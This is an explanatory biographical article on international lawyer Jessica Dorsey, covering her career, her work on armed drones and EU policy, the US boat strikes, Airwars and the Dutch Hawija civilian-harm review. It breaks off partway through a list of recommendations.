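# Jessica Dorsey: career and work in international law, from armed drones to algorithmic warfare

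## Who is Jessica Dorsey, and how did she come to work on the law of war?

Jessica Dorsey is an American and Dutch lawyer who works on the international law of military targeting, which governs whom a state may attack, by what means, and what it owes to the civilians nearby. She is an assistant professor of international law at Utrecht University, where she co-directs Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, a research platform on the use of algorithms, including artificial intelligence (AI), in military operations. She is also managing editor of the international law blog Opinio Juris and a board member of Airwars, a London-based organisation that monitors civilian harm from military action, mainly from the air. Before she turned to AI, she worked mainly on armed drones, which are remotely piloted aircraft that carry weapons.

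### Education and first jobs

Dorsey earned a B.A. in English at the University of Kansas in 2004, focusing on grammar and usage, then worked as an editorial assistant at a publishing house in Birmingham, Alabama. *Jessica Dorsey*, a profile by USD 437, the Kansas school district where she attended high school, traces her turn to law to a "happy accident" in which a repair shop fitted a car headlight wrongly. She moved back to Topeka and earned a J.D. at Washburn University School of Law in 2008, concentrating on civil, constitutional and human rights, with a certificate in international and comparative law.

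Dorsey's J.D., or juris doctor, is the professional degree that American lawyers take after a bachelor's degree, normally over three years. It requires no dissertation, though readers outside the United States easily mistake it for a research doctorate. Her research doctorate came much later. Utrecht University's *PhD Defence* announced the defence of her thesis for 22 January 2026, and the university's repository lists *Keeping Our Humanity* (2026) as her Doctor of Philosophy dissertation. Older profiles therefore call her "J.D., LL.M.", while a newer author page, Lieber Institute's *Dr Jessica Dorsey*, uses the title "Dr". However, ICCT's *The Boundaries of the Battlefield* (2013), an event page of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, already called her a "Ph.D. Researcher" thirteen years before the degree.

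She moved to the Netherlands in 2008. According to her law school's alumni magazine (Washburn Law, 2022), she finished her J.D. on the school's study-abroad programme, then took an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Utrecht. She completed the LL.M. in public international law cum laude in 2010, according to a biography printed with Dorsey and Paulussen's *The Boundaries of the Battlefield* (2013). Her thesis was on the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that states must shield their populations from mass atrocities and that other states may have to step in when they fail. She then worked on legal research projects and on a human rights initiative for the Municipality of Utrecht, and was a junior lecturer at the Utrecht law school in 2011. By 2013 she was a researcher at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

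Dorsey, who studied in both the United States and the Netherlands, told Washburn Law that classes at Utrecht are smaller and more collaborative than those in American law schools, where a professor questions one student at length about the day's cases. But she has modeled practical skills courses on Washburn's because she wants law to be "a verb" for her students, something they do.

### Her own account of her motives

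The headlight may explain why Dorsey went to law school, but her interest in armed drones grew out of her time there, as she explained in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2021). She studied law in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under the Bush administration, when the main legal disputes concerned torture and the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay. She said those disputes made her critical of her own government and taught her to press any government for transparency and accountability in its counter-terrorism work.

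She was recalling this more than a decade later, and the record supports it only loosely. Her master's thesis was on a different subject, and drones first appear in her biography in 2013, when she was helping a United Nations expert investigate their effects on civilians. She seems to have formed a set of concerns in the years after 2001 and later applied them to drones.

Dorsey said in the same interview that it took her "quite some time" after law school to see that law "isn't the only game in town". When she lobbied at the United Nations and the European Parliament, she was often one of only a few lawyers among diplomats, politicians and policy makers, and she had to put legal points in words that would persuade them. She still begins with the legal rules, but she thinks lawyers do themselves a disservice when they look to the law for every solution.

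### Posts to 2026

Her published profiles differ on a few details. ICCT's *Jessica Dorsey* and Washburn Law's *Graduate of the Last Decade* both list a post as senior legal and policy officer at Rights Watch (UK), a London-based organisation, but USD 437 and Opinio Juris' *Jessica Dorsey* omit it. None of the four dates the post, though ICCT lists it between her jobs at the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the University of Amsterdam. USD 437 gives 2019 as the start of the Amsterdam job, but Washburn's biography for an award she received in 2018 describes her as already teaching there. Unless the school revised that text afterwards, 2018 is the better date. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, says she leads the algorithmic warfare project, while Utrecht calls her its co-director.

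| Years | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010–2011 | Municipality of Utrecht, human rights initiative | Dorsey and Paulussen |
| 2011 | Utrecht University, junior lecturer | Dorsey and Paulussen |
| By 2013, to 2016 | T.M.C. Asser Institute, researcher | USD 437 |
| 2012 to present | Opinio Juris, assistant editor, later managing editor | Opinio Juris |
| From 2013 | ICCT, fellow | USD 437 |
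| From 2016 | PAX, project officer and coordinator of the European Forum on Armed Drones | USD 437 |
| Undated, after PAX | Rights Watch (UK), senior legal and policy officer | ICCT |
| 2018 or 2019, to 2020 | University of Amsterdam, lecturer | Washburn Law; USD 437 |
| 2020 to present | Utrecht University, assistant professor | USD 437; Utrecht University |
| By 2021, to present | Airwars, executive board member | E-International Relations |
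| Undated, to present | Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, co-director | Utrecht University |

### The rules on force

Lawyers separate whether a state may use force at all (*jus ad bellum*) from how it may fight once it does (*jus in bello*), as Paulussen (2012) sets out in *Testing the Adequacy of the International Legal Framework in Countering Terrorism*. A state can break either body of law while complying with the other. For example, a state lawfully defending itself can still carry out an unlawful attack.

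The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force on one another's territory. A state that wants to strike a suspect abroad therefore needs the consent of the government there, an authorisation from the UN Security Council, or a claim of self-defence. Most of the argument is about self-defence, because the state usually wants to act before the suspect does. The traditional test allows this only against an imminent attack, one that leaves "no moment of deliberation". John Brennan, then President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, argued in 2011 that terrorism calls for a more flexible idea of imminence. Dorsey and Paulussen wrote up a symposium held in The Hague in January 2013, where most of the experts who debated the point wanted to keep the test strict.

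International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, but only where an armed conflict exists. Almost any fighting between two states counts as an armed conflict. Fighting between a state and an armed group counts only if the group has some organisation and the fighting has some intensity. The rule of distinction then requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Because the harm and the advantage are both forecasts, the test depends on what the commander could reasonably foresee, not on the eventual number of deaths.

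Dorsey puts great weight on precautions, the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target or choosing a smaller weapon. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2025), she argues that a force must exhaust its precautions, and its wider duty of constant care for civilians, before and during the proportionality assessment. Suppose a strike now would kill two passers-by, a number the commander thinks acceptable, but the street will be empty in an hour and the target will still be there. Starting with precautions requires the commander to wait, rather than go straight to the proportionality assessment and perhaps approve the strike.

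Civilians die even when armed forces fully comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). In *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations*, Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025) treat IHL as a minimum and urge armed forces to reduce "lawful civilian harm" as well.

Human rights law, by contrast, forbids a state to take life arbitrarily and allows it to kill only as a last resort, when nothing less will stop a grave threat. Both bodies of law have a test called proportionality, which causes a lot of confusion, but in human rights law the test compares the force used with the danger the person poses.

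### One suspect, two legal frameworks

A targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a selected person who is not in its custody. Blank (2023), in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing*, describes the practice as occurring in peacetime or during conflict, so a lawyer cannot tell from the label which rules apply.

A man who commands fighters and plans bombings for an armed group is driving alone on an empty road. A drone has followed him for two days, and there is a police post a few kilometres ahead. In the first case, he is in country A, where the group has fought the government for years and the government has asked a foreign ally for air strikes. The government's consent settles the *jus ad bellum* question, and the fighting is an armed conflict, so IHL applies. His continuing role in combat makes him a target even when he is not doing anything dangerous.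 On the usual reading of IHL, nobody has to try to arrest him, so the police post is legally irrelevant. The operators must verify that he is the right man and take the other feasible precautions. With no civilians nearby, proportionality is not an obstacle, and the strike is lawful. If he stops in a crowded market, the operators must consider waiting and then judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, but the law may still permit some.

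In another version of the case, the man, the car and the police post are across the border in country B, which is at peace and whose government also consents to the strike. That consent means the foreign state does not violate B's sovereignty, but it does not waive the man's right to life, as one of the experts in The Hague pointed out. If there is no armed conflict, IHL does not apply, and the strike's legality under human rights law depends on the threat he poses now. Police can stop him down the road, so killing him is unlawful, however accurate the missile and even if it harms nobody else. Human rights law would permit shooting to kill only in an extreme situation, such as if he had a bomb in the car, was minutes from a bus station and no officer could reach him in time. Dorsey and Paulussen cite *McCann*, a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, on this point.

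The example is simpler than real disputes, and PAX's *Human Rights and Human Realities* (2025) rightly calls the choice between the two bodies of law challenging. Lawyers disagree about whether human rights law still applies in country A. In an exchange described by Dorsey and Paulussen, the American law professor Jens David Ohlin held that IHL, as the more specific law, displaces human rights law wherever the two overlap. Gabor Rona, a human rights lawyer, replied that international courts apply both. Israel's Supreme Court took a middle course, ruling that the army may not attack a civilian who takes part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means. Under that approach, the police post could matter in country A too, though the international lawyer Marko Milanovic tied the ruling to the degree of control Israel had over occupied territory.

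In country B, the question is whether a state's human rights duties apply when it uses drones abroad. In the *Banković* case of 2001, the European Court of Human Rights held that duties under the European Convention are mainly territorial. One speaker in The Hague objected that such a rule encourages states to kill from a distance, and another objected that there cannot be a "black hole" where no law applies.

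The most consequential dispute was over whether an armed conflict follows fighters across a border. The United States maintained that its conflict with al-Qaeda followed the group's members wherever they went, as long as they kept fighting. If that is correct, the commander is as open to attack in country B as in country A, even though country B is at peace. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, called the theory novel and warned in 2011 that it would produce a battlefield without limits. The question was a practical one in 2013, when American drones were striking suspects in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. ICCT reported that most of the experts in The Hague agreed that the drone was not an unlawful weapon in itself, but that the way states were using it might not meet the law's standards.

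## What did she propose on armed drones, and what did European governments do?

European governments were involved in the American strikes that the experts debated in The Hague. In *Military drones in Europe* (2021), Dorsey and Amaral describe how US operators controlled drones over Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan through a satellite relay at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and how several European countries reportedly passed on intelligence that helped the Americans find targets. For about eight years, Dorsey tried to get those governments to agree on what they considered lawful, both for strikes they assisted and for strikes they might carry out themselves.

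### The UN inquiry and her employers

Dorsey helped Ben Emmerson investigate drones when he was UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies. Her profiles date the resulting report to 2013 or 2014. The earlier year fits best, because her biography in the 2021 paper gives 2013 and Emmerson's report to the General Assembly is dated 18 September 2013. Christof Heyns, the rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had submitted his own report on drones five days earlier.

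Dorsey researched international humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law at the T.M.C. Asser Institute. She was also a fellow at ICCT, a think tank on counter-terrorism and the rule of law, which published her first two European studies. In 2016 she joined PAX, which campaigns on weapons and the protection of civilians. There she coordinated the European Forum on Armed Drones, a network of campaigning organisations that tracks which countries are buying or arming drones and lobbies national governments. According to Open Society Foundations (2019), PAX and Amnesty International monitored the Dutch government's legal position because critics had accused the government of sharing intelligence with the US drone programme. Dorsey later worked for Rights Watch (UK), which focused on human rights in national security policy.

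Some of these roles overlapped, which is relevant to her proposals. In 2017 she advised the European Parliament as an ICCT fellow while PAX employed her to campaign on the same subject.

### Asking 28 governments what they thought

The European Parliament passed its *Resolution on the use of armed drones* on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions. Five political groups, from the centre-right to the left, had proposed it. Members declared that a drone strike on another state's territory violates international law if it takes place outside a declared war and without the consent of that state or the Security Council. They told EU governments to oppose and ban extrajudicial targeted killings and not to help other states carry them out. They also urged the Council to adopt an EU common position on armed drones.

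The Council, made up of national ministers, decides the EU's foreign and security policy, normally by unanimity, so one government can block a common position. A common position, which since 2009 has taken the form of a Council decision, commits every member state to bring its own policy into line. Parliament can only urge the Council to act.

In April 2015 Dorsey and Christophe Paulussen, her colleague at both Asser and ICCT, published *Towards a European Position on Armed Drones and Targeted Killing*, a study of how far EU states shared the American position. For it, they sent a questionnaire to the ministries of foreign affairs, defence and justice and to the intelligence services of all 28 member states. They also searched public statements and policy documents for anything that could count as an official view.

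The survey was a sensible way to start, but it could only capture what governments would tell two outside researchers or say in public. A state that helps with secret strikes has good reason not to disclose its role, so the survey is better evidence of declared policy than of practice.

In *A common European position on armed drones* (2015), a journal article based on the survey, Dorsey and Paulussen concluded that a common position would be difficult and politically sensitive to achieve, but that the EU should seek as much consensus as it could. They wanted a counterweight to the United States, whose legal claims they believed still raised serious questions, and they thought European criticism would carry more weight if it were unified. One contentious point was the American usage of the term imminence, and they quoted a criticism of it: how can a threat be "simultaneously imminent and continuing"?

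The survey left several legal questions open, and ICCT took them to an expert meeting in April 2016. The resulting report, *Towards a European Position on the Use of Armed Drones* by Paulussen, Dorsey and Boutin, examined targeted killing under human rights law, what transparency and oversight require in practice, and what a European state owes the people affected when it assists another country's strikes, for example by sharing intelligence. PAX and ICCT published it on 17 October 2016 and launched it in New York during the UN General Assembly's disarmament debates.

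The third question mattered most for Europe at the time, since far more European states could help with a strike than could launch one. According to ICCT's account of a seminar where Dorsey and Bérénice Boutin discussed the report, EU states still needed to clarify some basic points, including when they may use force without the host state's consent and what limits apply to attacks on enemy fighters during an armed conflict.

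### The model Council Decision of 2017

Parliament's human rights subcommittee then asked Dorsey for a more concrete proposal. She presented a draft in Brussels on 22 March 2017, and Parliament published the final version that June as *Towards an EU common position on the use of armed drones* (2017). It contained a model Council Decision that ministers could in principle have adopted.

According to VICE, Dorsey argued that the matter was urgent because armed drones were lowering the threshold for using force and President Trump was about to relax American standards she already considered flawed. She pointed to a US strike the week before on a mosque and community centre in Syria, which had killed or injured up to 50 people. She said the EU would find it hard to condemn anyone else's use of drones if it had no position of its own. Britain was then the only EU member that had fired weapons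 from drones.

The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Towards an EU Common Position on The Use of Armed Drones*, an entry in a database on reparations, sets out the main provisions. Member states would have had to:

- submit their targeting decisions and drone deployments to an independent oversight body;
- explain the legal basis for each use of force, and release the number of strikes and of people killed and injured, country by country;
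- investigate promptly and independently every incident in which force caused death or serious injury;
- let courts review strikes afterwards, without state secrecy or national security standing in the way;
- compensate survivors and the families of the dead after unlawful strikes, and strive to redress grievous harm to civilians even after lawful ones.

The model applied the same legal standards to assistance, which it defined to include intelligence, infrastructure, logistics and satellite communications. The inclusion of satellite communications would have covered the base at Ramstein, which the United States uses. German courts considered the use of Ramstein without such a clause, in a legal action against the German government that followed the deaths of three members of the bin Ali Jaber family in a 2012 strike in Yemen. In March 2019 a court in Münster ruled that Germany must act to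 ensure that the United States respected international law in using the base. The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig overturned the ruling in November 2020.

Under the model, a state also could not justify force abroad as self-defence by its own perception of an imminent threat on another state's territory. Read literally, this is stricter than even the traditional imminence test. A government with an active counter-terrorism campaign seems very unlikely to accept it.

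Speakers from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the EU's diplomatic service and Parliament debated the draft at the workshop. Some members of Parliament supported common principles. Others objected that the EU already had a common position in the 2014 resolution, and that a regulation on drone exports was more urgent. The first objection is weak, because a parliamentary resolution does not bind governments and the 2014 text itself asked the Council for a common position. The second was stronger, because a European rule on strikes would not bind buyers outside Europe. Article 36's *First Committee briefing book* (2017) noted that the published briefing included recommendations on export controls.

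Accounts of the workshop differ on where the resistance came from. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, members of Parliament did not agree on whether to pursue the matter at EU level. But the briefing's abstract describes broad support in Parliament and no agreement between member states. The second account is more convincing, given the 2014 vote and the Council's silence afterwards. Either way, the decision was up to the ministers, as PAX acknowledged in *EU seeks unity on armed drones* when the paper came out. Meanwhile, organisations in the European Forum on Armed Drones planned to take the paper's recommendations to national governments.

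### Guidance instead of law

Four years later Dorsey wrote about the subject again with Nilza Amaral, a project manager at Chatham House, the London international affairs institute that published their paper. Britain had left the EU by then, and they addressed their recommendations to both Britain and the EU.

Dorsey and Amaral first argued that drones make some policies possible. They were answering people who think the debate over drones is misdirected because special forces and intelligence agencies also carry out targeted killings, which would make the policy the problem and the drone incidental. A drone can watch a place for up to 24 hours and send back live video while its crew sits safely at home, so a government can strike in remote places where it would otherwise have to risk pilots or soldiers. Dorsey and Amaral also addressed the related argument that weapons have always put more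 distance between enemies, replying that history can explain a present harm but does not justify it.

The reply depends on whether drones make governments more willing to use force. Dorsey and Amaral cited three statements that suggest they do. General Stanley McChrystal, who had commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, said in 2015 that confidence in drones could lower the threshold for using force. The British defence ministry said the same year that fewer military casualties might reduce political risk and so change the threshold. Barack Obama said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Only Obama was describing something he had seen happen. The statements are decent evidence because they come from people in a position to know, but none of them measures the effect. Germany's most senior soldier, Eberhard Zorn, rejected the worry outright. He wanted armed drones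 because the pilot of an unarmed one can only watch when troops below come under attack.

The paper centres on a distinction between transparency and accountability that Dorsey had drawn in 2017. Transparency means giving out information that is relevant, accessible, timely and accurate. Accountability means that officials must answer for what they do and that people have recourse when a state fails in its obligations. A government that published the number of people it killed by mistake, but neither investigated the deaths nor compensated anyone, would be transparent without being accountable. Accountability without transparency is harder, because nobody can pursue a death that the state has concealed. Transparency also requires the published figures to be accurate. Britain reported that its air strikes had killed or injured 4,315 Islamic State fighters between 2014 and 2019 and killed one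 civilian, a claim that Dorsey and Amaral said "challenged credulity".

They combined both ideas with legality to explain what makes a drone operation legitimate. An operation is most legitimate when it is lawful, the public can find out about it and someone answers for it, and falling short on any of these makes it less legitimate. They argued that meeting these conditions serves armed forces as well as civilians, because allies trust a partner that investigates its mistakes, and crews can talk about what they have seen. A Dutch F-16 pilot whose 2015 strike in Mosul killed four civilians was not allowed to discuss it, which made the psychological aftermath harder for him.

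Dorsey and Amaral quote two American analysts they relied on, Larry Lewis and Diane Vavrichek, who observed that the public responds to perceived legitimacy, and that "effectively hiding illegitimate practices" also keeps controversy from growing. If so, a government that expects to keep its secrets has less self-interest in being open, a difficulty Dorsey and Amaral do not resolve. The argument from self-interest works best where journalists, courts or monitoring groups are likely to find out anyway. Elsewhere, the case for openness has to rest on what governments owe their citizens and the people they strike.

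#### What they asked for

The 2017 text would have bound governments. In 2021 Dorsey and Amaral instead proposed a guide to best practice, with the EU leading the drafting and Britain taking part. They accepted that a binding document would provide a stronger framework, but thought EU countries were unlikely to reach the unity and commitment it would need, and that insisting on it might stall any common understanding. They also mentioned governments' interest in acquiring drones and keeping their forces relevant.

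Under the guide, states would publish their legal and policy rules on drone use and on sharing information for strikes, their rules of engagement outside armed conflict, their risk assessments and an account of how they decide on a strike. They would report civilian casualties and, where possible, details of the intended targets. National parliaments would develop their own ways of scrutinising strikes, and members would receive legal and technical training. A state would assess the legal risks before helping another country and review the partnership regularly afterwards. A country that lends an airbase would set conditions, such as a time limit, access to strategic documents on strike decisions and compensation for mistaken killings.

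The 2021 paper keeps much of the substance of the 2017 proposals, including the attention to countries that only assist. Its largest concession is on secrecy. In 2017 Dorsey wanted courts to hear cases unhindered by national security claims. The 2021 paper recommends wording that takes national security into account, to "bring governments into the fold". It limits secrecy by drawing on the Tshwane Principles, expert guidelines on secrecy and the right to information. A government that withholds information must show that the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, and an independent authority and the courts must be able to check this.

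Dorsey still supported a common position, which the paper mentions as one way to clarify the law. The suggestion comes from a role-playing exercise that Chatham House held in November 2019, in which military, academic and civil service experts advised an imaginary European task force. In the scenario, a terrorist group had attacked a military conference, and its members were in countries where the coalition had no UN mandate. Drone footage showed children playing football next to the house where the suspects met. The players decided against a strike because they lacked clear consent from the countries concerned, saw no evidence of a specific imminent attack and feared heavy civilian casualties. The organisers then announced that the same cell had struck two European capitals. The legal advisers came under more pressure to find a justification, but the group could not agree, and the chance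 to strike passed.

Dorsey and Amaral concluded that clearer legal interpretations would help in such cases. The exercise partly supports this, because they report that advisers "looked hard to find a path to justify the strike", which is easier when the rules are vague. But the same vague rules also stopped the strike. The organisers offered no alternative to a drone, so the exercise could not show whether having a drone made the players readier to use force.

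### What the governments did

The Council appears never to have adopted a common position on armed drones. PAX complained that it had stayed silent despite Parliament's repeated attempts to raise the subject. Clapp wrote in *Military drone systems in the EU and global context*, a May 2025 briefing for members of Parliament, that military drone use remained within the exclusive competence of the member states and that the EU did not regulate it as it does civilian drones. The European Parliament's resolution of 22 January 2026, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, opens with a long list of the laws, strategies and decisions it builds on, which includes no Council position on armed drones. This doesn't prove that none exists, but the list would probably have included one.

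Dorsey and Amaral's milder proposal, for an EU guide, seems to have fared no better. Clapp's account of the rules on military drones covers international law and Parliament's demands but includes no such guide. The two had expected governments to accept guidance more readily than law, but many governments probably did not want to commit to either while they were still deciding what to buy. In December 2019 the German parliament rejected a motion to procure armed drones by 526 votes to 69 and, in the same session, a motion to outlaw them by 485 to 54.

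Dorsey was right that more countries would acquire armed drones. In early 2021 she and Amaral counted four European states confirmed to have them: France, Serbia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. France, the only EU member of the four, had carried out its first strike in Mali in December 2019, days after arming its fleet. The United States had given Italy permission to arm its drones in 2015, but Italy had not disclosed whether it had done so. Dorsey and Amaral expected armed drones to spread further across Europe.

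Poland had no large drones when they wrote, but later that year it became the first EU customer for the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, according to Clapp, and it went on to lease American Reapers. At least two EU states therefore have aircraft of this kind, and others are developing them. Greece announced its own combat drone in 2023, and Spain is spending close to €495 million on a tactical model that can carry 150 kg. France, Germany, Italy and Spain signed a €7.1 billion contract in 2022 for 60 Eurodrones, large long-endurance aircraft whose planned missions include armed ones, but the project is late.

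However, a count of large drones no longer shows much of what is happening. The 2021 paper dealt mainly with aircraft over 600 kg, the type the United States used against terrorism suspects. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have turned to small, cheap drones that explode on impact, and Clapp reports that no EU military has enough of them to sustain fighting on the Ukrainian scale. These are weapons for a war between armies, in which nobody disputes that IHL applies. In 2017 Dorsey was concerned with whether European states would follow the United States in killing suspects far from any battlefield. That question is now less prominent, but it remains unanswered.

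Parliament's priorities have moved in the same direction. The 2026 resolution still requires all military use of drones to comply with international law, including human rights law, but most of it concerns production, supply chains, training and defence against Russian drones. In it, Parliament calls the rules of engagement for drones unclear and asks governments to make sure that the rules let their forces respond to new threats.

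## What does she do at Opinio Juris, at Airwars and for the Dutch defence ministry?

Dorsey has been with the blog Opinio Juris since 2012, through every change of job. Its name is the legal term for a state's belief that the law requires it to act as it does, which is one of the two elements of customary international law. Three American law professors, Chris Borgen, Peggy McGuinness and Julian Ku, started the blog in 2004 or 2005 (its pages give both years).

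### The blog and its managing editor

According to Opinio Juris' *About* page, more than 3,000 people in over 70 countries read the blog on an average day, and courts, arbitrators and government officials have cited its posts. In 2013 the editors told advertisers that their readers included military lawyers and legal advisers to major Western governments. These are the blog's own claims, but John Bellinger took it seriously enough to write for it as a guest in 2007, when he was the US State Department's legal adviser.

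Academics and practising lawyers write most of the posts, each in a personal capacity, and they often disagree. Jens David Ohlin, who argued at the Hague symposium that IHL displaces human rights law, was one of the blog's permanent members until 2018. That year most of the permanent members stepped back, and the blog partnered with the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers. The editors announced in Opinio Juris (2018) that they would stay editorially independent and that "the invaluable Jessica Dorsey" was staying.

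Dorsey joined Opinio Juris in March 2012, when she and An Hertogen became its first two assistant editors. They started "Emerging Voices", a yearly symposium for academics and practitioners early in their careers. On a blog, a symposium is a series of invited posts on one theme, usually spread over about a week. When Hertogen left, her colleagues described her work in Opinio Juris' *Thank You, An Hertogen* (2015) as organising symposia, editing submissions, fixing technical problems and producing weekly news round-ups. Dorsey's work was presumably similar.

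Opinio Juris' *Welcoming Our New Assistant Editors for Review and Editorial Team Updates* (2025) introduced four assistant editors who would review submissions and shorten the wait for a decision. Two more handle daily operations, and an editorial assistant helps with copyediting and special projects. The blog does not publish a job description for its managing editor, but its staff announcements appear under Dorsey's name, and she seems to oversee much of this work. Ku and another law professor, Kevin Jon Heller, have day-to-day responsibility for the site as a whole.

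Other people organised the blog's main symposia on military AI. Lena Trabucco and Magda Pacholska ran the one in April 2024 (*Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*), to which Dorsey and Marta Bo contributed a post on software that helps commanders choose targets. Two lawyers at NATO's cyber defence centre and a professor at Exeter organised the July 2026 series (Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák, 2026, *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*). The blog also ran three posts ahead of a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, without naming an organiser. Dorsey did introduce a symposium in November 2025 on open-source investigation, which means establishing facts from public material such as satellite images and videos on social media. It grew out of a conference at Utrecht, where she helps teach the subject.

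### Drug boats and drone strikes

On 2 September 2025 US forces killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean, in the first of a series of strikes on vessels that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. By mid-December Human Rights Watch (2025) had counted 26 strikes and at least 95 deaths. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer in Barack Obama's first term, condemned the campaign in the *New York Times* as "extrajudicial killing on the high seas", but insisted that it was nothing like the targeted killings he had helped to review. In *Drug Boats, Drone Strikes and the Dangers of Avoiding Mirrors*, Dorsey agreed with his condemnation but disputed the contrast he drew with those earlier killings.

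She summarises three arguments that Johnson made. Congress authorised force against al-Qaeda in 2001 but has never authorised a war on drug cartels. The authorities routinely arrest and prosecute drug traffickers, whereas al-Qaeda's members were hiding where no police force could reach them. Obama's officials carefully debated each strike, while Trump's celebrate "maximum lethality".

Dorsey accepts that the boat strikes are unlawful. The United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels, so human rights law applies rather than IHL, and a suspected courier who poses no immediate threat to life should be arrested. Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion and added that the same rules apply when soldiers do police work. When a reader of her essay brought up the record of the navy unit involved, Dorsey replied that questions about who counts as a fighter do not arise here, quoting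 the law professor Adil Haque: "There is no armed conflict, so there are no legitimate targets." On this view, even a reported second strike on survivors clinging to wreckage is murder rather than a war crime.

She disagrees with Johnson about the earlier period. She argues that government lawyers stretched the 2001 authorisation well beyond what Congress intended, by reading "associated forces" broadly and loosening the definition of an imminent threat. In any case, an act of Congress cannot override the UN Charter or the right to life. She also doubts that careful meetings prove much. Officials said for years that drone strikes killed very few civilians, but investigators who visited the sites in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia repeatedly found otherwise. The Obama administration eventually published total casualty figures, but it withheld the strike-by-strike assessments needed to check them.

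Her main example is the strike on al-Majalah in Yemen on 17 December 2009, when an American cruise missile carrying cluster munitions killed dozens of civilians. Yemen's government said it had carried out the attack. A leaked diplomatic cable quotes President Saleh telling American officials, "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours." The strike took place in Obama's first year in office, so it is strong evidence against Johnson's description of a scrupulous system.

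Johnson's argument about arrest is his best, and Dorsey never really answers it. The US Coast Guard routinely stops drug boats, while nobody was going to arrest an al-Qaeda commander in remote Yemen. This difference makes the Obama strikes easier to defend than the boat strikes, but it doesn't establish that they were lawful. The United States had no duty to attempt an arrest in an armed conflict, and outside one, the difficulty of an arrest was no excuse for killing.

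Dorsey says the two administrations are not identical, but she argues that years of secretive killing away from battlefields, under very flexible legal theories, made it easier for a later president to drop the remaining limits. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that the Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with criminal groups. Earlier administrations made a similar claim about al-Qaeda, and this one extends it to drug gangs. WOLA (2026), a research and advocacy organisation on Latin America, traces the strikes to the executive's reckless use of the word "terrorist". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that the administration had neither listed the groups it was fighting nor published a detailed justification under international law.

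But the essay cites no official or legal memo that relied on the Obama precedents, so the resemblance doesn't establish causation. Al-Majalah is evidence of secrecy and civilian deaths, but it doesn't show how Trump's lawyers reasoned. An administration prepared to act on a theory that most outside experts reject might have done so regardless of what its predecessors did. The more modest version of her claim, that the earlier strikes made this kind of killing familiar and so made the next campaign politically easier, is persuasive. People do seem to get used to such strikes quickly. By July 2026, after nearly 11 months of boat strikes, WOLA found that new videos of them got very little attention in the American news.

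In her reply to the reader, Dorsey also agreed that the problem "has little to do with the particular tool being used". This is slightly at odds with her 2021 paper with Nilza Amaral, in which they argued that drones make some policies possible. Both views can hold if drones make killing more tempting but do not affect whether it is legal. Still, by 2025 her emphasis had moved from the aircraft to the legal claims behind the strike.

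### Airwars

Dorsey's case against Johnson depends on outsiders' checks of what governments said, and she cites Airwars among those who attributed the al-Majalah strike to the United States. Airwars monitors, assesses and preserves claims of civilian casualties, presses the warring parties to be open about them, and advocates for the people affected, as its policy specialist Megan Karlshoej-Pedersen explains in *Tracking civilian harm from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* (2025).

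Airwars researchers collect reports of each incident from local news, social media and other public sources, often in the local language, and record a minimum and maximum number of civilians killed. They then grade the incident by the strength of the evidence, and treat it as confirmed only when a military accepts responsibility. This method picks up deaths that a military watching from the air would miss, but only if someone reported them, and several posts may repeat the same mistaken source. Airwars totals are hard to interpret without the range and grade, which show these uncertainties.

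The introduction to the 2025 symposium on open-source investigation credits Airwars with prompting the US-led coalition against Islamic State to acknowledge more than 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria (Dorsey (2025), in *Symposium*). The result is impressive, but a member of Airwars' board wrote the introduction, and journalists were also pressing the coalition.

Dorsey has a seat on the executive board and, according to HCSS, also chairs the Dutch Airwars Foundation. Her published profiles do not describe the daily work of either post. Airwars' staff, not its board, compile the casualty records.

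### Hawija and the Dutch consortium

The Netherlands took part in the coalition's air campaign, and in June 2015 its aircraft bombed an Islamic State facility in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The bombing set off a secondary explosion that devastated the surrounding area. The blasts killed at least 85 civilians, injured hundreds more, and destroyed the town's electricity substation and six schools. The Dutch public learned only in October 2019 of the Hawija bombing and the strike in Mosul that had killed four civilians.

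The defence minister faced five parliamentary debates and three votes of no confidence, then ordered a review of how the ministry dealt with civilian harm. That review began what the participants call the Roadmap Process, a series of meetings between the ministry and a consortium of outside organisations. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research programme at Utrecht University, lists the consortium's members as Airwars, PAX, the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the university itself. Dorsey is part of the consortium. She works for Utrecht, sits on the board of Airwars and used to work for PAX.

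The consortium published its first recommendations, PAX's *After 'Hawija'* (2021), after four sessions with the ministry. In 2022 the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, announced a ten-step plan that Airwars says drew partly on that advice. A second round of workshops, held every two months in 2023 and 2024, led to the 16 recommendations in Airwars (2024). The main ones would have the ministry:

- count damage to services such as power, water and health care as civilian harm, as well as deaths and injuries;
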